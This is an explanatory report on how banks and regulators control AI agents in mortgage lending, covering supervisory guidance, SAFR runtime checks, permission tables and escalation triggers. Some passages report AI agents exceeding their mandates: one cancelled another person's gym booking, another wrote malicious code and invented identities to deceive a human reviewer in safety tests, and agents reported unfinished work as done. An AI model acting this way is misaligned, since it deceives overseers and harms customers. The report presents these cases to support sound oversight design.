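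The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) April 2026 amendments to Regulation B, listed in its *12 CFR Part 1002*, concern discrimination and do not change the duty to give reasons. The CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The changes took effect on 21 July, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading of the law.

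For a lender that uses an agent, the amendment weakens one reason to look for patterns across cases. Toles and colleagues found that models labelled deposits as possibly foreign far more often when the sender had a non-English name. An applicant who complained about such a pattern under Regulation B would now have to argue that the lender treated people differently because of national origin, and intent is hard to prove when a language model is involved. A mortgage lender could still face a claim based on discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act, since the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015.

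### What American supervisors expect

From 2011, American banks' main guidance on checking models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

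The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI models, which a footnote describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". This divides a mortgage process awkwardly, because the guidance covers a statistical credit score but not the agent that orders the score, reads it and acts on it.

AI agents are still subject to supervision even though the guidance leaves them out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still apply their general risk management and governance to them. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), accepts that the old framework did not fit language models but objects to removing it without a replacement, since examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who is accountable for them. The agencies also announced plans to request information on banks' use of AI, which Goodwin's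 *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took as a sign that formal guidance was coming.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its examiners. It covers "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI, and focuses on generative and agentic systems. The OCC distinguishes prior approval from monitoring much as banks do, and ties the amount of human involvement to an action's consequences, how reversible it is and how autonomous the system is. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC also says a reviewer needs expertise, information, authority, and the ability to reject, change or stop what the system does.

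The framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers, with Tier 1 the most critical. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts "real-time credit decisioning" in Tier 1 and "SI-assisted underwriting" in Tier 2. A mortgage agent that recommends an outcome to an underwriter seems to belong in Tier 2, and one that refuses applicants by itself in Tier 1. One scoring factor is whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a refusal notice, which connects the framework to Regulation B. But Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the tiers come with no fixed controls. Moving an agent from one tier to the other therefore does not automatically require a reviewer.

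The OCC is stricter about limits on what an agent may do. It suggests that a bank state in testable terms which actions the agent can take alone and which call for "review, approval, abstention, or escalation". Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) adds that examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. Under the OCC's approach, Sol's truck loan payoff in Rupawalla's test could count against the bank because the agent departed from its approval, even though the unapproved amount was the correct one.

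The framework is weaker than a rule. It mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, and the OCC tells examiners that banks need not assess themselves against it. But examiners may still refer to it when they judge a bank under existing standards, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. The OCC does not supervise the nonbank companies that make many American mortgages.

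In October 2026, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were also asking banks how they approve and track agents' actions, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how staff can shut an agent down. The story, published in Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity, so it is weak evidence about lending. The FDIC has separately asked how its technology examinations can distinguish unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

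### Named managers in the UK

The FCA has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI. On 19 October 2026, it published examples of good and poor practice, with 20 short case studies, and stated that they create no new requirements. It lists clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers among the common features of firms using AI responsibly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

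The FCA found poor practice at firms that had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision. National Law Review (2026) also reports that the FCA wants meaningful oversight, not box-ticking. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that, in the FCA's view, a firm that depends on people to prevent poor outcomes should consider whether to change the model or how it uses it. For example, if a lender's reviewers keep correcting the same overtime calculation, the lender should fix the calculation.

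UK regulators can go beyond good-practice examples and hold individual managers accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each of a bank's senior managers has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can take action against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In December 2025, Jessica Rusu, then the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that the FCA would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). Mills's review left the regime unchanged (A&O Shearman, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026). The Paypers reports that the FCA considers the firm and its senior managers responsible even when a supplier built the AI.

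The FCA expects senior managers to know enough to challenge how their area uses AI, and considers it good practice for them to take responsibility for the risks from the design stage. Managers do not have to approve an agent's actions or understand all its technical details. A manager who lets an agent clear loan conditions on its own may have acted reasonably if the bank tested the agent, set limits and monitored the results. This would be harder to show if the manager had never asked for the error rate.

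The regime has no prescribed responsibility for AI, so each bank has to decide who is accountable, which is difficult when one agent runs a whole process. At the example lender, the 12 assumed steps could fall under the heads of mortgages, payments and technology, with the chief risk officer overseeing all of them. If the agent misreads a payslip, the head of mortgages may blame the technology, and the head of technology may blame the lending policy. Naming one manager for the whole process would avoid that argument, but that manager would be answerable for systems other people control.

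### International guidance and the buyers of mortgages

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, began consulting on guidelines for AI risk management. Under the proposed guidelines, a firm's board and senior management are responsible for AI risk, and the firm should keep an inventory of its AI systems, judge how much each one matters, and apply controls in proportion, including human oversight. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI on 10 June 2026. The FSB cannot bind banks, so its work will affect them only if national supervisors adopt it.

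American mortgage lenders may feel more pressure from the companies that buy their loans. Two of these, the government-backed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, set their own requirements for lenders that use AI. Freddie Mac's requirements took effect in March 2026 and call for written policies, accountable management and continuing checks on the systems. These requirements are contractual, so they also apply to the non-bank lenders that the OCC does not supervise.

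Some errors can also cost the lender money when it sells the loan. The lender vouches for the information in each file, and the buyer can require it to buy back a loan that breaches that promise. If an agent overstates a borrower's income and the lender sells the loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the buyer may complain even though the borrower won't. Regulation B's duty to explain refusals wouldn't expose that mistake, because the loan was approved.

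### Whether prior approval can last

In her June speech, published as *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026) warned that keeping a person in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She was discussing agents that shop, pay and trade, not making a general case for fewer approvals. She said that regulators had not built their frameworks with autonomous agents in mind, and that firms might need more sophisticated governance and accountability. For trading, she raised the possibility of guardrails similar to circuit breakers, which would limit or stop trading across a market when faulty models cause a collapse. She did not discuss mortgages or propose that agents should refuse people credit without supervision.

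Banks and insurers had expressed similar doubts earlier. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, one each for smaller and UK-focused banks, global banks, and insurers. According to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), the rise of agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the results of whole systems. These firms would save money if supervisors accepted fewer human approvals. The summary names no speakers and gives no data, so it is evidence only of what some firms think.

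Their argument is still a good one for errors that many files share. In the earlier example, an agent misapplies the overtime rule in 120 files a month. A reviewer who reads one file at a time may find each income plausible, but a colleague who compares results across all the files could notice that people who work overtime are doing unusually badly. The OCC also warns that oversight may lose its value when people have to approve too many actions or have too little time to intervene.

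The seriousness of the volume problem depends on what the bank sends for approval. The example lender's agent takes an assumed 24,000 steps a month. If a person spent two minutes on each, that would take 800 hours, or more than five full-time jobs at 150 hours a month. If the lender refused one application in ten and a person spent half an hour reviewing each refusal and nothing else, the 200 reviews would take 100 hours, or less than one job. These rates and times are also assumptions, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if they changed considerably.

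A mortgage lender therefore can't dismiss human review of refusals as unaffordable or too slow. Breeden's point is much stronger for payment agents.

The strongest reason to have a person review refusals is that correcting a mistake afterwards may be too late. Monitoring could reveal the overtime error after a month, and the lender could then offer to reconsider 120 applications, but some of those applicants would already have lost the home they wanted to buy. EU and UK law also entitles many people to a human review after an automated refusal, so banks there need capable reviewers anyway. ING has so far gone further by having an employee make the final decision on every application.

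Reviewing only refusals misses approvals based on overstated income, and it works only if reviewers find the errors. These weaknesses suggest that a lender should keep reviewing refusals and add the testing and monitoring that the roundtable participants wanted, not that it should let the agent refuse people on its own. Most supervisors' documents are compatible with this combination.

People at the Bank of England disagree more about whether new rules are needed. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of its Financial Policy Committee, argued in November 2026 that delegating work to agents with imperfectly aligned aims is an old problem. The Legal 500 reports that he stressed governance and accountability but did not call for new regulation. Breeden had left the possibility of new regulation more open. If regulators write new rules, they will probably start with payments and trading, where prior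 approval is least practical.

### One refused application in three places

The table shows the main duties that would apply in December 2026 if the agent refused a loan to the borrower whose income it misread as $6,400 and sent the letter without any reviewer. The amounts could also be in euros or pounds. The table assumes that the lender in each place is a bank and that no especially sensitive data played a part.

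| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent refuse alone? | Only under an exception in Article 22, such as necessity for a contract | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, if the bank can explain the refusal |
| What must the bank tell the applicant? | That it has refused and, under the EU's mortgage credit rules, that it did so automatically | That it took a significant decision by automated means | The specific principal reasons, or how to request them |
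| Can the applicant insist on a person? | Yes, if the bank relied on a contract or consent | Yes | No general federal right |
| Who answers for the refusal? | The bank | The bank, and potentially the responsible senior manager | The bank |

In the EU, the bank must give the request to someone who can change the decision. That person should check the payslip, because rechecking the agent's arithmetic would only confirm the ratio of 45.3%. The applicant can also ask for a copy of the personal data the bank holds and have an inaccurate figure corrected, which gives them a good chance of finding the $6,400 themselves. From December 2027, the AI Act may also require the bank to have trained people oversee the agent, unless the bank was using it before then and has not significantly changed its design.

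The British applicant has similar rights to human review, access and correction. They can also complain to the bank, which normally has eight weeks to give a final response, and then take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge. If the same misreading affected many applicants, the FCA could ask the responsible senior manager what they had done to prevent it.

The American applicant receives a letter citing "excessive obligations in relation to income." The applicant can ask the bank to look again, but federal law does not require it to, and Regulation B does not require the letter to state the income the bank used. Including that figure would cost the bank almost nothing and would let the applicant spot the mistake.

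## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

A bank can set much of an agent's authority before any case arrives by listing the actions the agent could take and deciding how much freedom to allow for each. This list becomes the core of the agent's mandate. Setting limits for each action works better than setting one limit for the whole agent, because the same agent may be able both to ask for a payslip and to refuse the loan.

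### Four tests for each action

Whether an agent may act alone depends mostly on how much the action affects the customer, how much money it puts at risk, whether the bank can undo it, and how uncertain the agent's inputs are. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, lists the same four factors in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. Pan thinks a rejected loan may need human judgement but assembling documents may not. Banks have a financial reason to make this distinction. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running one banking customer-service agent.

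The four tests can give conflicting results for the same action. Refusing an application costs the lender almost nothing that day, but the borrower may lose a home. Ordering a second appraisal by mistake wastes several hundred dollars but does not change whether the borrower gets the loan. A bank that averaged the results could rate both actions as moderate, so it is safer to rate each action by its worst result.

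For the third test, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, whose lead author is a former acting head of the OCC, sorts actions into 12 classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. Drafts and recommendations are fully reversible, letters to customers are hard to reverse, and payments are irreversible. The highest classes include changing access rights and creating other agents, because these can expand what the agent can do next. On this scale, even an unsupervised agent that only reads data is a lower risk than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, though sensitive data can change that ranking.

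Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time, which Besanson (2026) calls the reversibility window in *SARC*, a design for enforcing limits on agents. Before the lending decision, staff can correct an income figure in seconds, but a correction made after the refusal letter may come too late for the borrower. An escalation has to reach a person before the window closes, and if nobody answers in time, the action does not go ahead. That default suits payments but works less well for refusals, because an American lender has only 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision.

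For the fourth test, the bank can judge in advance only the usual quality of each type of input. Data directly from a credit bureau, for example, is more dependable than a photographed payslip. The bank uses the triggers it applies to each case to identify whether a particular payslip looks doubtful.

### How SAFR checks an action

On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of companies published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper on enforcing an agent's mandate while it is working. The companies included HSBC, JPMorganChase, OCBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. SAFR places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and the action that follows. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is meant for actions such as approving credit applications, making payments, executing trades, filing regulatory reports and handling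 insurance claims.

Suppose the mortgage agent is about to mark the buildings insurance condition as met. It first produces what SAFR calls the governance envelope, a structured record of the proposed action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. Here the envelope might identify the loan, the condition and the insurance certificate. Software then checks the agent's identity against a register before checking anything else, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains.

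The next component is the controls repository, a rulebook that the bank fills with its own policies, legal requirements, product rules and the mandates users have given. For the insurance condition, the rules might require a certificate that names the right property and covers at least the loan amount. A disposition engine compares the proposed action with these rules and returns one of four outcomes. "Deny" blocks the action. "Escalate", a form of prior approval, holds it until a person decides. "Auto-execute" lets it proceed, and "observe" lets it proceed but flags it for monitoring.

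An audit log then records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome, in a form that reveals any later tampering. The checks run again at the agent's next step, according to Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, a sales page for a platform that implements SAFR. Even at 50 milliseconds each, rule checks in ordinary software would take only 20 minutes of computing for the example lender's assumed 24,000 steps a month. A person spending two minutes on each step would need 800 hours.

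A bank can build an agent that produces the envelope itself, or use a gateway to intercept an existing agent's calls to other systems. A gateway is probably easier to use with an agent bought from a supplier, but the bank may learn less about why the agent attempted an action.

SAFR is an industry proposal. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and neither sets nor anticipates supervisory expectations. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because earlier voluntary AI frameworks in Singapore later shaped MAS's supervision. This is a prediction, though MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

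MAS's actual expectations are in its general guidelines on AI risk, finalised on 7 October 2026. They take effect in two phases, in October 2027 and October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that the guidelines call for stronger controls on AI used in credit decisions, but they do not prescribe SAFR's design. The SAFR use cases that Rajah & Tann Asia lists cover payments, wealth management and client engagement, so they offer little evidence about mortgages.

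### Why the check sits outside the agent

Limits that a bank writes only into an agent's instructions can fail, because the agent can misread or ignore them. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and then could not restore it. A booking system that made this check would have blocked the cancellation, whatever the agent's instructions. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* makes the same point about spending limits, which offer little protection if the payment system lets the agent exceed them.

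Besanson compares four places to put a limit on an agent. The prompt is the weakest. Code that directs the agent's work is better, but the agent may find another route to the same system. A tool that refuses a forbidden request is stronger still, and the strongest limits are in systems outside the agent, such as the bank's access controls. Sometimes the bank can do without a rule, because an agent with no tool for releasing money cannot release it.

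An agent trained to avoid violations still needs a hard limit, and Besanson gives a short proof. Suppose an action gains *G* points if it goes well and loses *M* points if it breaks a rule, which happens with probability *ε*. The average score is (1 − *ε*)*G* − *εM*, which is above zero, and so better than doing nothing, whenever *ε* is less than *G* / (*G* + *M*). If finishing a file gains 1 point and breaking a rule loses 99, the threshold is 1%. An agent that maximised its score would take an action with a 0.5% chance of breaking the rule, and would break it about 10 times over 2,000 applications. A larger penalty lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero. Real agents do not maximise a score exactly, so the proof shows only that a penalty gives no guarantee.

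The check should also be ordinary software where possible. Besanson warns that using another language model makes the check slow and gives it the unpredictability it is supposed to limit. Software that compared each payment with the approval on record would have caught many of the unapproved or incorrect payments in Rupawalla's test.

### Maker-checker between agents

A bank with several agents needs maker-checker controls between them as well as between its staff. Otherwise one agent could collect the loan details, another prepare the payment and a third submit it, together doing something the bank allows none of them to do alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends testing the whole chain for this reason. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes an emerging rule that no one should be able to request, approve and execute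 the same movement of money.

As a safeguard, a bank can limit a chain of agents to the permissions they all share, which Besanson calls authority intersection. If the agent that collects documents asks the payment agent to send money, the request fails because the first agent has no authority to pay. The payment has to start from a loan that someone with authority has approved.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits an agent serving a customer to actions that the customer has authorised, the employee using it is permitted to take and the task requires. An agent working on a son's application could not open his father's accounts, even if the employee could.

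Two agents on the same model may make the same mistakes, so a person rather than a second agent should approve large payments. The bank must also be sure who that person is. SC Media reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. The institute found 19 unauthorised actions across 122 test runs. An employee should therefore approve payments through a login that no agent can use.

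An approval must also apply to one exact payment. Suppose an employee approves sending $320,000 to a title company's account. An hour later an email arrives with new bank details, a common fraud in home purchases. If the employee approved only "funding the loan", the agent could send the money to the new account under the old approval. PYMNTS describes finance chiefs tying approval to the exact amount, recipient and account so that the agent cannot alter the payment afterwards.

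The approval should also expire after one use. ITWeb gives the example of a payment request that times out. The first payment may have gone through, so an agent that retries without checking could pay twice.

Exact matching would have stopped Gemini's oversized transfer in Rupawalla's test. It would also have stopped Sol's truck loan payoff, where the approved amount was itself wrong. That would have delayed the payoff, but the approver could then have corrected the figure.

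*Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes a design for agents in financial markets that separates reserving the money, giving final authorisation, executing the transaction and reconciling the result. A mortgage agent could reserve the money a few days before closing and prepare the payment. An employee would authorise the payment once the borrower had signed, and software would then check the money sent against the approval.

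### Permissions for a mortgage agent

The table illustrates how the four tests apply to the example lender, using SAFR's names for the outcomes. It assumes that local law allows each automated action.

| Action | Normal outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request a missing payslip | Auto-execute | A mistaken request costs the borrower a few minutes |
| Order a credit report | Auto-execute, once per application | The cost is small, but repeated requests may affect the borrower's score |
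| Order an appraisal | Observe | The lender may not get the fee back, so staff watch for duplicates |
| Ask the borrower to explain a deposit | Observe | One request does little harm, but a pattern of requests could be discriminatory |
| Record monthly income | Observe | Staff can correct it before the decision, but the agent may misread the payslip |
| Mark a condition as met | Observe | Staff can reopen it before closing, but agents sometimes report unfinished work as done |
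| Approve an application within policy and below a set amount | Observe | The lender can usually withdraw before making a binding offer |
| Refuse an application | Escalate | The borrower may lose the home before anyone corrects a mistake |
| Change the account that will receive the loan | Escalate | The new details may be fraudulent |
| Release the funds | Escalate | The amount is large, the payment is hard to recover and maker-checker applies |
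| Change its own permissions or create another agent | Deny | The agent could remove the limits on its other actions |

These outcomes apply when an action satisfies the rules. The engine would deny an attempt to clear the insurance condition if no certificate were on file. The details of a case can also change the outcome from "observe" to "escalate".

If the lender refuses one application in ten, as assumed earlier, staff receive 200 applications a month from refusals alone, so the escalation rate cannot fall below 10%. Staff would also release the money for up to 1,800 loans a month, which would take 90 hours if each release took three minutes. The employee who releases a payment checks it against the approved loan but does not reopen the payslips, so the lender counts these releases separately from escalated cases. A loan can therefore be an unreviewed case even if an employee signed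 off on the payment.

Letting the agent approve loans is the most debatable permission in the table. ING leaves that decision to an employee, and a borrower who gets a loan they cannot afford may suffer more than one who is wrongly refused. "Observe" is defensible only if staff check enough approvals before the offers become binding. A lender that cannot do this should choose "escalate".

A lender could be much stricter and require a person's approval before each change the agent makes to the bank's systems, as in the loan-origination example in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. If half of the example agent's 12 steps involved a change, staff would have to approve 12,000 changes a month. For most of those changes, staff time would be better spent reviewing refusals and checking loan approvals.

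### Widening and narrowing the mandate

A new agent should start with less freedom than the table gives it. In shadow mode, the agent proposes actions on real applications while staff do the work as usual, and the lender compares the agent's proposals with what staff did. *Context Is Not Authority* uses the same stage to test new rules before they take effect. Staff make mistakes too, so someone has to investigate the disagreements instead of assuming the agent was wrong each time.

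The lender should decide in advance how much evidence is enough. If an agent makes no material error in *n* independent cases, the lender can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. That means a rate below 1% after 300 cases without a material error, and below 0.1% after 3,000. The example lender handles 3,000 income assessments in a month and a half, but it handles only 200 refusals a month, so collecting 3,000 of them would take 15 months. Refusals can do borrowers the most harm and are also the slowest to provide the necessary evidence, which is another reason to leave them with staff.

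The formula is too generous when errors share a cause. The lender could collect 300 cases without an error in about three working days, but they might include few people who work overtime and nobody whose employer is about to change its payslip. The lender should therefore also set a minimum trial period and require enough cases of each difficult type.

Shadow mode does not test how the agent handles borrowers' replies, because borrowers never receive its messages. After the trial, the lender might let the agent act only with prior approval, then move selected actions to "observe" for smaller loans, and raise the loan size limit if the results remain good. Approvals that staff give without much thought are poor evidence that the agent is ready for the next step.

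The lender also needs to test the limits themselves, because a policy may restrict an agent to reading customer data while the agent's login still allows it to change that data. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* distinguishes between limits that a bank has only documented, limits that it has tested, and limits that an independent assessor has tested.

A bank should restrict an agent's permissions more quickly than it expands them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists changes that would normally cancel an earlier assurance, such as a new kind of high-risk action, the removal of an important control, or a model update that could alter the behaviour the bank tested. Its sample assurances last a month at most. In one example, a supplier releases a new model for an agent that handles payment exceptions, and the bank suspends the assurance until it has retested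 the agent.

Retesting everything after each change would be expensive, so the lender should match the retest to the change. After a new overtime rule, it should retest income assessments and the approvals that depend on them, but not requests for payslips. A new model could alter any step. The lender can keep using the old model while the new one runs in shadow mode, and return to the old one if results get worse. Even a routine update can change a lending decision, as it did in Han's experiment.

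Banks may eventually want mandates that change in real time, for example by lowering payment limits during a wave of fraud. Pan asked a senior leader at a global bank whether this was possible, and the leader said the question was difficult and needed more analysis. Automatically narrowing a mandate seems much easier to defend than automatically widening one, since narrowing it by mistake would usually cause delay and extra work for staff.

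### Actions that are permitted but wrong

The main objection to this system is that a fixed rule lets through any action that satisfies it, even if the facts are wrong. Suppose the agent again reads a $6,400 monthly income as $7,400, which brings the borrower under the lender's 43% debt-to-income limit. The agent is also on the register and the loan is within its mandate, so the engine lets the mistaken approval proceed and the audit log records it in full.

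Besanson accepts that if a rule misses a kind of harm, the bank can audit the system only against the wrong specification. In Besanson's simulation of a purchasing task, repeated with 50 random starting points, exact rules let through no violations of the hard limits. But the simulation counted only breaches of the written rules, so it does not show whether those rules missed any kind of harm.

It is better to write rules about the evidence as well as the action. The lender could require the monthly income to agree with the year-to-date total on the same payslip. If a salaried borrower's June payslip shows $38,400 for six months, the monthly figure should be $6,400, and the engine would escalate an approval based on $7,400. A misread monthly income would pass this check only if the agent also misread the year-to-date total to match.

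Such rules create work for staff because pay rises and bonuses produce legitimate mismatches. If 5% of the example lender's applications failed the comparison, staff would receive 100 more cases a month. The lender could reduce that number by allowing a small difference, but would then miss small misreadings, including some that move a borrower across the 43% limit.

Limits on the total value of an agent's actions help contain errors that get past the evidence rules. ITWeb notes that many small refunds can add up to a substantial loss. The same is true of loan approvals, even if each is below the lender's maximum. A daily cap on the agent's total lending would limit the damage while staff looked for the cause.

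Neither kind of rule detects a forged payslip whose figures all agree. To detect one, the lender needs information from outside the borrower's documents, such as payroll data directly from the employer.

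## Setting the triggers that send a case to staff

An agent's mandate sets limits for every case, while triggers pick out the cases that a person should see, including some where the agent stays within those limits. No single trigger catches every error, and each one sends staff some files with nothing wrong, so a lender has to combine several and decide how sensitive to make them.

### Five kinds of trigger

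Fixed rules are the oldest kind of trigger. A rule might send a file to staff when a bank statement is missing, or when the income on the application differs from the payslip by more than 2%. ICE Mortgage Technology's *The exception-based underwriting playbook* (2026), written to sell loan software, gives other examples: a large deposit from an unknown source, a change in variable income, or a debt that appears on the credit report but not on the application.

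American lenders used such rules long before AI agents. Fannie Mae (2010) told lenders to underwrite or submit a loan again if a recalculation raised the debt-to-income ratio by three percentage points or more, even if the ratio was still within the 45% limit. The borrower in the earlier example earns $7,400 a month and would owe $2,900, a ratio of 39.2%. If the lender discovers a car loan costing $250 a month, the ratio rises to 42.6% and the rule applies. If the car loan costs $200 a month, the ratio rises to only 41.9% and the rule does not apply. Any tolerance lets through problems that fall just inside it. For a new second mortgage on the same property, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* allows no tolerance and requires the lender to underwrite the loan again.

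Removing a rule can have consequences too. The Federal Housing Administration, part of the US housing department (HUD), insures mortgages and has its own automated scorecard. According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, a loan that receives an "Accept" normally doesn't need manual underwriting. In 2013, HUD began requiring manual underwriting for borrowers with a credit score below 620 and a debt-to-income ratio above 43%, whatever the scorecard result. It dropped this requirement in August 2016. HUD (2019) said that removing the requirement had contributed to a significant increase in the higher-risk loans it insured, though other changes in the market could also have contributed.

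Fixed rules fail when nobody foresaw the problem, or when the agent has misread both of the figures that a rule compares.

A confidence trigger sends a file to staff when the agent reports too little confidence in its answer. It suits cases such as a blurred payslip on which the income could be $6,400 or $7,400. It typically fails when the agent misreads the payslip but reports near-certainty.

A novelty trigger sends staff cases unlike earlier ones, such as an application with a payslip from an employer the lender has never dealt with. It can work even when the agent's confidence is misleadingly high. But many unfamiliar payslips are easy to read, and the trigger may miss a forged one that copies a familiar layout exactly. Novelty triggers can also slow applications from particular groups, such as recent immigrants with foreign documents, so the lender should check whose applications they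 select.

Other triggers depend on what the customer says. Suppose a borrower writes that her husband has died and asks whether she can go ahead with the loan on one salary. An agent might treat this as a routine update, remove the husband's income and recommend refusal. A distress trigger should bring in a member of staff before that happens. Keyword searches will miss distress expressed indirectly, and a language model that judges tone will miss some distressed customers and wrongly flag others who aren't distressed.

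Disputes also need a person. If a borrower objects that her income is not $6,400, an agent that rereads the same payslip may repeat its mistake and reject the objection. A request for a person is easier to recognise than a dispute, but an agent can still delay the transfer by offering more help first. The lender should transfer anyone who asks, without having the agent judge their reason.

An outcome trigger depends on what the agent proposes to do. The example lender sends staff every proposed refusal, an assumed 200 a month, however certain the agent appears, partly because bad data can produce a refusal. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* says that serious errors in a credit report can make its underwriting engine return "Refer with Caution", and it lets lenders consider underwriting such loans manually. This trigger misses mistaken approvals. It can also miss borrowers whom the agent turns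 away without formally refusing, so it should also cover files closed as incomplete and offers of much smaller loans.

### When the agent lacks a decisive fact

A fixed rule easily catches a missing document if every file needs the same ones, but a missing fact is harder to catch when the agent must first work out which fact the decision depends on. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* tested this on applications for small-business insurance.

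The researchers used a language model to write a 143-page underwriting guide covering 127 types of business. They created five applications for each type, 635 in all. Of the five, one met every rule, one plainly broke a rule, and one could be judged only by combining several facts. For example, a 12,000-square-foot shop that uses half its space to sell groceries exceeds a 5,000-square-foot limit on grocery sales. The other two applications left out a decisive fact. Simulated outside data supplied that fact for one but not the other, and the right answer for the latter was to refer it to a person.

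The study compared a single prompt, a system that also retrieved passages from the guide, and an agentic system with separate steps for finding missing facts and checking complicated rules. The table gives the share of correct decisions when all three used GPT-5.2.

| Application | Single prompt | With retrieval | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Plainly breaks a rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
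| Requires several facts together | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact, available elsewhere | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact, not available | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

The two approaches differed most on the 127 applications that the evidence could not settle. With a single prompt, the model accepted or rejected about 55 of these instead of referring them, compared with about 20 for the agentic system. The extra steps also mattered more than the choice of model, since the agentic system scored 85.1% overall with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, ahead of GPT-5.2 with a single prompt.

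All the data were synthetic, although people checked the applications and the expected answers. The test files lacked the bad scans and contradictory evidence found in real ones. The agentic system also differed from the others in several ways, so the results don't show which step produced the gain. Still, 20 unsupported decisions out of 127 is a lot for a system with a step devoted to finding missing facts. A mortgage lender could add a stricter check by having the agent list each fact behind its decision with its source document. Ordinary software would then escalate any file with an unsourced fact.

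### What makes a confidence figure useful

A confidence figure needs two properties, calibration and discrimination, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures separately. Calibration means that confidence matches the actual success rate, so work given 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that correct work receives higher confidence than incorrect work.

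A confidence figure can be well calibrated without helping staff choose which files to review. About 94% of the example lender's files contain no error. If the agent gave every file a confidence of 94%, it would be well calibrated, but staff could not use the figure to tell which files were more likely to contain errors.

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, for which zero is a perfect score. They often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

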